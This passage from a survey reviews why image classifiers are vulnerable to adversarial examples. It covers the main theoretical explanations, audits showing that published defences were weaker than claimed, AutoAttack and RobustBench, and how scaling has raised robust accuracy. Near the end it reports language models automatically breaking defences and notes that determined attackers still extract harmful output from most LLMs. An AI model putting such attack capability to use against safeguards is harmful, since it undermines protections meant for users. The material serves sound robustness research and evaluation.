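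Gilmer and colleagues then checked whether handwritten digits have the same geometry as the sphere. They found a region of pixel space that contains 1% of MNIST images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a typical one. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about five times closer than the geometry of the data required. MNIST differs from the sphere because its images vary mostly along a few directions rather than equally in all of them, so errors at the far end of one of those directions can be far from the other images.

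### Why the theorems say little about photographs

Gilmer and colleagues' limit applies only to classifiers that make errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed that condition. They considered images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and any classifier that divides the cube into classes. Take a class to which the classifier gives no more than half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with probability at least

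$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The exponent here includes a later correction. $U$ is the highest density the class reaches anywhere, relative to an even spread over the cube. If the class were spread evenly, $U$ would be 1, and the formula would give more than 99% for ε = 1. A distance of 1 is small compared with the diagonal of the CIFAR-10 cube, which is about 55.

Photographs of one kind of object are far from evenly spread across the cube, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured how much of the cube real classes occupy, using images of vegetable seeds and food as well as AI-generated pictures. They enclosed each class in the smallest box aligned with the directions in which its images vary, and wrote the box's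 volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$. For images of 32 × 32 pixels, λ averaged between 0.80 and 1.28, and it rose with resolution.

Even at 0.80, $U$ is at least $e^{2458}$, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 28, which is enough to turn any picture grey. The estimate of λ is rough, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had to make most of the images by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred originals per class. But λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the formula to cover the perturbations that fool networks. The theorem is correct but implies nothing about these photographs. A robust classifier for them may still not exist, because classes can be compact and still lie very close together.

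Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the complexity of images limits robustness more than their dimension does. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, and proved that this does not change the best achievable robustness if the perturbation budget is scaled to match. Networks with standard training still became easier to fool on the bigger digits. They attributed this to weak training. They also compared 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10 images, which have almost the same number of inputs. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training.

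Real photographs become easier to attack at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained networks on the same pictures at four sizes. Fooling one adversarially trained network on 90% of the seed photographs took a typical change of up to 6.6 steps out of 255 per pixel value at 64 × 64, but only 1.2 steps at 400 × 400. The total L2 length of the change was about 3 at both sizes, but in the larger image it was spread over 39 times as many values. The study does not determine whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

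### Too little data

A robust classifier may exist even when the training set is too small to find it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that this happens in a very simple setting in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Each example has $d$ input values and belongs to one of two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The average example of one class is a vector $\theta$ of length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical entry has a magnitude of about 1, and the average of the other class is $-\theta$. Each example is its class average plus independent Gaussian noise in every entry, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about $d^{1/4}$ times a small constant.

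For large $d$, the noise in any one entry hides the signal, but across all entries combined the signal is stronger than the noise, so a single example $x$ with label $y$ is enough to learn from. With high probability, a classifier with weights $w = yx$ misclassifies at most 1% of new examples.

Robustness takes many more examples. For an L∞ budget ε between roughly $d^{-1/4}$ and a constant, Schmidt and colleagues show that averaging $n$ examples is enough if

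$$n \ge c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

where $c$ is a constant. They also prove that no learning method can succeed with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples. Below that number, the expected robust accuracy is about 50%, which a classifier could match by always giving the same answer. At a fixed budget, the gap between one example and $\sqrt{d}$ examples widens as the images get larger.

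The formula follows from the linear argument. Weights copied from one example consist mostly of noise of size σ. This noise cancels on ordinary inputs, but an attacker who matches its signs can shift the score by about $\varepsilon d \sigma$, while the signal contributes only about $d$. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the attacker's shift falls below the signal once $n$ exceeds about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

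The amount of data needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model, in which every input value is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many examples, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 removes small perturbations completely and can learn from one example. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a rounding step to an MNIST network made it almost as robust at ε = 0.1 as the best network then known. Success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on photographs.

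On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a large network adversarially until it classified almost all of its training images correctly under attack. It classified only 47% of test images correctly under attack, and 87% without an attack. One would expect a shortage of data to produce such a large gap between training and test accuracy under attack. The theorem can't be used to calculate how many photographs would close the gap, because nobody knows how closely photographs resemble the Gaussian model.

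### Too few parameters for a smooth fit

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, argued that networks may also be too small. They measure smoothness with the model's Lipschitz constant $L$, its limit on magnifying changes. Their theorem concerns a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it says

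$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About $n$ parameters can be enough to fit $n$ labels, but then $L$ must be at least about $\sqrt{d}$. To keep $L$ near 1, the model needs about $nd$ parameters. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, that is roughly 150 million parameters. The model needs fewer if images effectively vary in far fewer than 3,072 ways.

The theorem has three main assumptions. The inputs must come from a distribution, or a mixture of a moderate number of distributions, with the same concentration property as the high-dimensional sphere. The training labels must contain some noise, and the model must fit them more closely than a perfect predictor could given that noise. Finally, the parameters must be bounded in size, and small changes to them must alter the function only slightly, which rules out artificial models that pack unlimited information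 into one parameter.

In outline, the proof is a counting argument. On concentrated data, a smooth function is almost constant, so any given smooth function has only about an $e^{-nd/L^2}$ chance of matching the random part of $n$ labels. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinct functions. One of them is likely to match only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, and rearranging this gives the law.

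Mądry and colleagues had already found that small networks can fail to learn anything useful under adversarial training when larger ones succeed, which is consistent with the law. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, combines results of this kind with Schmidt and colleagues' theorem and concludes that robust training needs both a lot of data and a lot of parameters. But the law gives only a necessary condition. A large model can still be rough, and standard training doesn't particularly favor smooth ones. As with the bounds for AlexNet, a large Lipschitz constant doesn't mean there is an error near any particular photograph. And the law applies only to models that fit noise in their labels.

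### Dimples around the training images

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, also explain adversarial examples by the shape of the decision boundary. They picture the image manifold as a thin sheet in pixel space. Early in training, the boundary moves until it runs alongside the sheet. Training then presses shallow dimples into the boundary, so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. Every image ends up close to the boundary in the direction perpendicular to the sheet. A step in that direction leaves the set of natural images, which would explain why perturbations look like noise. On this account, adversarial training makes the dimples deeper.

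For evidence, they approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They then compared attacks along the sheet with attacks perpendicular to it. Attacks along the sheet needed much larger changes, and the changes looked more meaningful.

The main criticism is that this comparison would give much the same result without any dimples. The sheet has far fewer dimensions than pixel space, and confining an attack to any small set of directions weakens it. If a network's gradient is spread evenly over 3,072 directions and the attacker may use only 100 of them, the usable part of the gradient is about √(100/3072), or 18%, of its full length. The attacker then needs a change more than five times as long. The result shows that perturbations mostly point off the sheet, as almost any direction in pixel space does.

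Later theory supports part of this picture. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) credits Vardi and colleagues and Melamed and colleagues with proofs that trained two-layer networks have adversarial examples. Melamed and colleagues' proof covers data confined to a flat, low-dimensional subspace. Each training step changes a first-layer unit's weights by a combination of the training inputs, so the part of the weights perpendicular to all those inputs keeps its random starting values. In this setting, an attacker can exploit those leftover values, and the network never develops the carefully placed boundary that Shamir and colleagues describe.

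### Which explanations predict transfer?

Szegedy and colleagues had found that adversarial examples transfer even between networks that shared no training images, as the linear explanation predicts. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier, whose weights are about the same whichever sample of the data it learns from. A perturbation that matches the signs of those weights should then fool all the networks in the same way.

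To test this, they made adversarial examples with the maxout network and tested the two shallow models on them. When the maxout and softmax models both made a mistake, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, out of nine possible wrong digits. When the maxout and RBF networks both made a mistake, their answers matched 54.3% of the time. The softmax model, which is more linear, matched the maxout network more often, but even the strongly non-linear RBF network shared many of its errors. Goodfellow and colleagues say that their hypothesis doesn't account for every shared mistake.

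The geometric theorems guarantee that errors lie close to most points, but two classifiers can satisfy them with errors in different places. The data-shortage argument only partly predicts transfer. In Schmidt and colleagues' proof, one perturbation per class defeats every classifier learned from the same sample. But if two averaging classifiers learn from separate samples, the noise in their weights is independent, so a perturbation that matches the noise in one will mostly cancel out in the other. The law of robustness has a similar gap, since the noise in one set of labels is independent of the noise in another.

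Boundary tilting and the dimpled manifold only partly explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar photographs can tilt their boundaries along the same low-variance directions. But there are thousands of those directions, and a perturbation transfers only if both boundaries lean the same way along the same ones. If overfitting or random starting weights determine how a boundary leans, the boundaries of separately trained networks should rarely match.

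An explanation can predict transfer between networks that share no training images only if it identifies something in the data that pushes both networks the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues offered such a mechanism. They said that classifiers trained on different samples learn similar weights for the same reason that they work on new images. Yet they also compared these classifiers to a Potemkin village, or façade, because they work well only on naturally occurring data. They did not test whether the direction that fools the networks also helps to predict the correct label.

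## Why have thousands of papers not produced a solution?

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking published defences, kept a public list of papers about adversarial examples. It had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, a research group at the university is continuing the list, using a text classifier trained on Carlini's entries. By 1 September 2026, the group had listed another 2,806 papers.

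Only some of these 16,000 papers propose solutions. Carlini's list covered the whole subject, and the titles that Waseda's classifier picked for August 2026 include attacks on malware detectors and face recognition, patterned clothing that hides its wearer from a person detector, benchmarks, surveys, theory and defences. The classifier keeps any paper it rates at 40% or higher, so the newer figure also includes papers on neighbouring subjects, such as tampering with training data, and even a benchmark of quantum machine learning for power grids.

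Only some of these papers propose defences. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, estimated that the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each received 50 to 100 defence papers at their most recent meetings. Most published defences that other researchers have examined closely turned out to be much weaker than their designers reported.

### Three audits of published defences

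In a typical failure, researchers propose a change to the network or its input, run a standard attack such as PGD, and report high robust accuracy. Others then design an adaptive attack, one that takes full account of how the defence works, and most of the reported robustness disappears. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that defenders have the harder task, because they have to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one that does.

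In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Detectors are meant to recognise and reject adversarial examples rather than label them correctly. Six of the ten did significantly worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was there. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

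One of these detectors added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to the ten MNIST digits. It caught 98.5% of the adversarial digits that Carlini and Wagner had made for an unprotected network. When they attacked the protected network directly, every attempt succeeded, and the average L2 length of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10, about which the designers had made no claims, the detector caught 70% of adversarial images but also rejected 40% of ordinary ones.

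Carlini and Wagner concluded from this result that the supposed marks of adversarial examples were not intrinsic to them. If all adversarial examples carried some mark that ordinary images lack, removing it should have taken a much larger change to the image. The detectors had instead learned to recognise the output of particular attacks.

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits set in the original papers. Four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy, and the others to 5%, 9% and 55%. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some of the papers combined with their defence.

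The remaining two defences were forms of adversarial training. One kept 15% accuracy, and the other, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% on CIFAR-10. Attacks on the Mądry defence often succeeded, but they didn't contradict its designers' claims.

After that audit, researchers began to test their own defences much more rigorously. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, say that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018, and then to nearly all. They picked thirteen defences from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, each built on a different idea, and defeated all thirteen. Most were no more robust than a baseline model. Twelve of the teams whose defences were broken agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

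Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Many designers had tested their defences with an adaptive attack that had broken somebody else's, without adjusting it to their own. The failures were also familiar, and Carlini was most worried by papers that argued at length that their defences did not rely on obstructing the gradient when they did.

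None of the audits used a random sample, so their results can't be used to estimate a failure rate for all defences. But the selection doesn't seem to have favoured weak ones. Athalye and colleagues took every ICLR 2018 defence that met their criteria, and Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had initially chosen. A more serious reservation is that Carlini took part in all three audits. However, Croce and Hein at the University of Tübingen independently used an automatic test and also found that published robust accuracies were usually too high.

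### How a defence can look stronger than it is

PGD finds adversarial examples by following the gradient uphill. A defence can obstruct that search without removing a single adversarial example. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing so:

- The defence includes a step such as rounding, which has a gradient of zero or none at all.
- It makes random choices, so that each gradient the attacker computes belongs to a slightly different network.
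- It repeats a computation many times, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control on the way back.

In each case an attacker can usually construct a good enough substitute gradient, for example by averaging over the random choices. Biggio and colleagues had encountered a similar problem in 2013, when nearly flat scores made neural networks look robust.

The gradient can also vanish by accident. If $z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$, $p_i$ the probability it computes from that score, and $y$ the correct class, the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

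$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

Every term shrinks towards zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. If a network gives three classes the scores 3, 1 and 0, and the first is correct, that class has a probability of about 0.84 and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 doesn't change how it labels any image, so its robustness doesn't change either. But the probability of the second class is now about $10^{-87}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then also zero, so it gives PGD no direction in which to change the image.

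Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a published CIFAR-10 network. A version of PGD using cross-entropy lowered the network's accuracy only slightly, from 81.3% on unaltered images to 79.7%. With a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, accuracy fell to 41.2%. The network's designers had themselves reported 43.2%, so they had not been misled.

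Even with a good gradient, the search may fail because it takes too few steps, takes steps of the wrong size, or maximises the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues found several evaluations in which the attack's loss could reach its maximum without the network making a mistake, so even a perfect search might fail.

Finally, the attack may not take the defence into account. The detector that caught 98.5% of adversarial digits was tested on perturbations computed for a network without the detector.

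Athalye and colleagues list signs that a defence has hidden its gradient, though a defence can show none of them and still not be robust. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a defence that does worse against black-box attacks has probably hidden its gradient. The same is true if single-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones, or if random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD misses. Allowing larger perturbations should also raise the attacker's success rate, which should reach 100% when there is no limit on their size.

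A weak attack also causes problems when designers use it for adversarial training, because the network learns to resist only the examples that the attack finds. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training on its own.

Carlini blames the persistence of weak tests partly on incentives. Researchers who spend six months building a defence and then break it have nothing to publish. Checking someone else's evaluation is even harder than doing one, and there are so many submissions that some go to reviewers who have never done either. He also thinks conferences reward sweeping claims. He says a paper that claims protection against every kind of attacker is almost certainly wrong, while sound papers with narrower claims get rejected. This is the opinion of a researcher who specialises in breaking defences, and his only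 data is an estimate of the number of submissions.

### A standard test

If designers can't be relied on to attack their own work properly, a fixed test might do it for them. Croce and Hein built one called AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and requires no tuning. An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four.

Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with steps of twice the budget. At set intervals they check their progress, and if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, they halve the step size and go back to the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss whose basic form is

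$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the scores 3, 1 and 0 this is −2/3, and it is still −2/3 after multiplying them all by 100. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth tries random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradient.

The table gives robust accuracy for four CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of about 8/255. Three are published defences, here called A, B and C.

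| Network | Reported | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, new loss | Smallest change | Random search | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| A | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| B | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| C | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

Each attack fails badly on at least one network. Testing network A with only the cross-entropy attack would have given 89.5% accuracy under attack, even though the network has no robustness. On network C, the attack that uses no gradient did best, which is one of the warning signs.

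Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers, all of which made no random choices. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for the other it differed by only 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. Several defences presented as the best available were less robust than Mądry and colleagues' network from 2017.

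Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack the standard test for RobustBench, whose leaderboard had more than 120 entries when they described it. They exclude networks whose gradient is generally zero, networks that make random choices, and networks that run an optimisation loop on each input. These exclusions correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradient. An excluded defence might still work, but RobustBench can't show whether it does, because no standard attack is reliable against all such defences.

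AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of networks that meet the rules. It reduced network C's reported accuracy from 52.4% to 18.5%, which was still too high. When Croce and colleagues ran the random search from 30 starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. They have since added a warning that appears whenever the random search lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result. The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained, so that an adaptive attack can correct an entry. Without such corrections, designers could build defences that resist AutoAttack's four methods and little else. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test.

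The leaderboard has made it easier to see what works. Its best entries at the time were all refinements of adversarial training, with additions such as extra data. The figure for Mądry and colleagues' own network has hardly moved since 2017, and the three strongest attacks on it differed by less than 0.1 points. The refinements to adversarial training have brought gradual gains but have not solved the problem, and they still reduce accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) notes that RobustBench, still the most widely used benchmark, lists no networks with standard training, so readers cannot see that loss of accuracy on the leaderboard.

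Tramèr and colleagues had insisted in their 2020 audit that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences they studied. Language models may prove them wrong. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models can break defences without an expert's help. On defences written in the style of security-competition exercises, Claude Sonnet 3.5 succeeded 75% of the time and the later Opus 4 79%. On real research code, Sonnet 3.5 succeeded 13% of the time and Opus 4 30%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures are weak evidence of the present limit, but they show that a machine can now do some of the work that Tramèr and colleagues thought required experts.

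### Is a small perturbation the right target?

Researchers may also have been solving the wrong problem, which better tests would not fix. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that papers on defences had mostly studied toy games unrelated to any specific security concern, because real attackers seldom have to keep their changes small. Goodfellow, who had helped devise the fast gradient sign method, co-wrote the paper.

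Attackers differ in what they are allowed to submit. The most restricted attacker is given an image and may make only changes that nobody can detect, while the least restricted may submit any input. Between these extremes, the input might have to keep its original content, look unsuspicious, or contain something specific, such as working malware.

One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and tries to evade software that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers want to see the match, so they will put up with a cropped picture or a re-filmed television screen, and pirates already use both tricks. A classifier that withstands changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value may well fail on a cropped picture, because cropping can change almost all of them by far more.

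Gilmer and colleagues also asked whether the attacker or the defender moves first. A detector can learn to recognise what an attack produces if the attacker has to choose a method before the detector is built, but it is likely to fail if the attacker can study it first, as in Carlini and Wagner's audit. Gilmer and colleagues suggested that clearer rules might have prevented some of the cycle of claims and refutations.

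People who deploy machine learning seem to have had similar doubts. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but lacked the tools to study them, and respondents saw the subject as futuristic. *Ares* attributes this partly to the unconvincing attackers that most papers assume.

Croce and colleagues give the usual reply, that resisting small changes is necessary for security even if it isn't sufficient. This holds when the attacker can set each pixel value directly, as with an uploaded file. It is less convincing when the attacker has to wear a disguise in front of a camera and cannot control pixel values to within a few steps out of 255.

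Small perturbations are also worth studying for reasons unrelated to attackers, and Gilmer and colleagues explicitly exempt such work from their criticism. Carlini and colleagues, in their 2019 guidelines on testing defences, note that networks can outperform people on ordinary images but do no better than random guessing after an adversarial change. They take this as a sign that networks and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways, and they treat robustness as a measure of progress separate from accuracy.

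Carlini and Tramèr returned to the subject with Rando and Zhang in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando et al., 2026), first written in 2025 and since revised. They accept that small perturbations are a toy problem, but are worried that it remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, even though it is unusually well defined. The size of the perturbation has a numerical limit, the attacker's aim is a wrong label, and anyone with the model's weights can repeat the test.

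Research has since moved to language models, where harmful output has no formal definition. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether output is harmful, and its judgments can be wrong. There is also no limit on what an attacker may type. Companies update their models without notice, so researchers may be unable to reproduce a result a month later. Rando and colleagues say that newer models may resist typical attacks better, but that a determined attacker can still get harmful output from most of them.

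They also present the opposing argument, that the field looks stuck only because it has finally moved from toy problems to real ones. They answer that attacks on real systems are worth reporting when the harm is clear, but that scientific understanding needs problems precise enough to show whether a method works. They argue that if researchers can't make progress on those problems, there is little hope for the vaguer ones.

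## How robust are the best image classifiers now?

In April 2026, the best network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard classified 73.7% of test images correctly under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network scores 44.0% on the same test, and a network with standard training scores zero. The record comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The method is still adversarial training, but with far more images, larger networks and longer training.

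### Where the gains came from

The table shows some of the networks on the leaderboard. The two numbers in a network's name give its depth and its relative width.

| Year | Images beyond CIFAR-10's own | WideResNet | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | None | 34-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | 28-10 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | None | 70-16 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
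| 2020 | Extra photographs | 70-16 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Both 2020 networks come from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* and have the same design. Extra photographs added almost 9 points of robust accuracy and nearly 6 points of ordinary accuracy, which fits Schmidt and colleagues' argument that robustness needs a lot of data. Since 2021, most of the leading entries have used generated images instead. Their quality seems to matter as well as their number. In 2023, 50 million images from a newer generator gave better results than 100 million had in 2021, though other training details may also have differed.

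Larger networks also improved robustness. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) trained networks of three sizes with 100 million synthetic images, and their robust accuracies were 58.5%, 63.4% and 66.1%, from the smallest network to the largest.

No network on the leaderboard that was trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images scores above 58.1%. About half of the improvement since 2017 therefore depends on additional images.

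### Claims above the record

*MeanSparse* (2024) is second on the leaderboard. It adds a step to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. With this step, the record-holding network scored 75.3% under AutoAttack. But the step also obstructs the gradient, and an attack that used a substitute gradient lowered the score to 73.1%, slightly below the original network's. On an earlier CIFAR-10 network, the step raised the score from 71.1% to 72.1%, but the same kind of attack lowered it to 68.9%.

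Two papers from 2026 report even higher scores, but neither result has been independently tested. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaces the last layer of an adversarially trained network with one that compares an image's features with a typical set of features for each class. In Wang's own test, this raised the record-holding network's robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered its ordinary accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. Wang acknowledges that the new layer obstructs the gradient, and devised a special attack to get around this. Given the experience with *MeanSparse*, a gain of 2.3 points under an attack by the defence's own designer is weak evidence.

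Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, make the bolder claim of 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. Their network's units behave like coupled oscillators, each pulling its neighbours towards a consistent state. Before learning the labels, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. Because the network starts from random internal states, they tested it with a version of AutoAttack that averages the gradient over 20 random draws.

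Perturbations computed for a separate ResNet-50 reduced the network's accuracy to 70.6%, already below the record. They did more damage than a direct attack with full knowledge of the network, which is a warning sign of a hidden gradient. Habibi and colleagues concede that stronger attacks may reduce the accuracy further. The result is also fragile, since raising the dimension of the oscillators from 2 to 4 improved ordinary accuracy to 92% but cut robust accuracy almost to zero.

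A defence that uses an image generator to clean each picture before classifying it had earlier scored 71.3% on the same type of test. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Kassis and colleagues have since shown that the robustness of such defences collapses when the attacker computes the gradients correctly.

### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, which leaves 600 images per class. The best robust accuracy RobustBench lists for CIFAR-100 is 42.7%, at the same budget of 8/255.

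On ImageNet, at the usual perturbation limit of 4/255, the most robust network in *VanillaBench* classifies 62.1% of images correctly under attack and 78.8% of ordinary images. The 62.1% figure comes from AutoAttack alone, so an adaptive attack may lower it. On a sample of 5,000 images, Wang measured accuracies under attack of 58.3% and 58.5% for two leading ImageNet networks, one of which uses *MeanSparse*.

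A much larger training set seems to have improved robustness on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports that a large vision transformer trained on DataComp-1B, which has about a billion images, beat the previous L∞ record by 11.4 points. If that record was a little under 60%, as the scores of other leading networks suggest, the new one is about 70%.

### Would more of the same be enough?

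Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether researchers could solve CIFAR-10 simply by continuing to scale up. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They made the images in seven ways, which differed in how closely the results resembled real CIFAR-10 photographs. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and of the training set:

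$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the training set grows. $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. The formula accurately predicted the losses of networks trained on images from two sources left out of the fit.

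According to the formula, the network and the training set should grow at about the same rate. The previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its number of training images. A network with 79 million parameters and the same training budget scored 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the larger network. For their record, Bartoldson and colleagues used 500 million training samples, equivalent to 10,000 passes through the original CIFAR-10 training set.

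The formula also predicts that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited data and parameters. To match estimated human performance, also about 90%, a network would need roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with just over $10^{21}$ for the record-holding network. That would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

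The prediction therefore extends the curve to about a billion times more computation than the largest experiment used, so the exact figures are unreliable. It also applies only to WideResNets trained with one recipe, and a better method could follow a different curve. There is much stronger evidence that the present recipe improves very slowly with more computation, because that evidence comes from within the range tested.

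### Images that no longer show their class

A limit of 90% could reflect a flaw in the formula, or it could mean that some attacked images have no correct answer. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the originals.

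The people correctly labelled about 64% of the altered images on average, and GPT-4 correctly labelled 44%. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had made the picture look like something else. The rest showed no clear object.

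If people correctly labeled all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.5%, very close to the limit the formula predicts. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the estimate for people to 96.5% and the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

The study was small, and its participants knew what the research was about. Judging by the reported drop in their accuracy, they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the original images, so the attack can't have caused every error. The match between the two 90% figures may be partly a coincidence. But an L∞ budget of 8/255 evidently allows some changes that alter what people see, at least in images only 32 pixels wide.

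This changes what 100% robust accuracy means. The benchmark checks a network's label for each altered image against the original label. If an attack alters an image of a horse so much that people no longer recognise a horse, a network must still label it "horse" to get a perfect score. A network whose labels matched people's on every image would score less than 100%.

It isn't clear how much less. The attack was designed to fool this particular network, and people might do worse on perturbations designed to fool them. Perturbations made for a less robust network would tend to fool people less. The 90% is therefore an estimate for one set of altered images, not a fixed human score on the benchmark.

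### What robustness costs

*VanillaBench* calculates how far the 186 robust networks on RobustBench's leaderboards fall below networks with standard training in ordinary accuracy. The table compares the robust networks' average accuracy with that of standard networks of the same or a similar design, and with that of the best standard network on record.

| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Average ordinary accuracy | Points below a similar design | Points below the best standard network |
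|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

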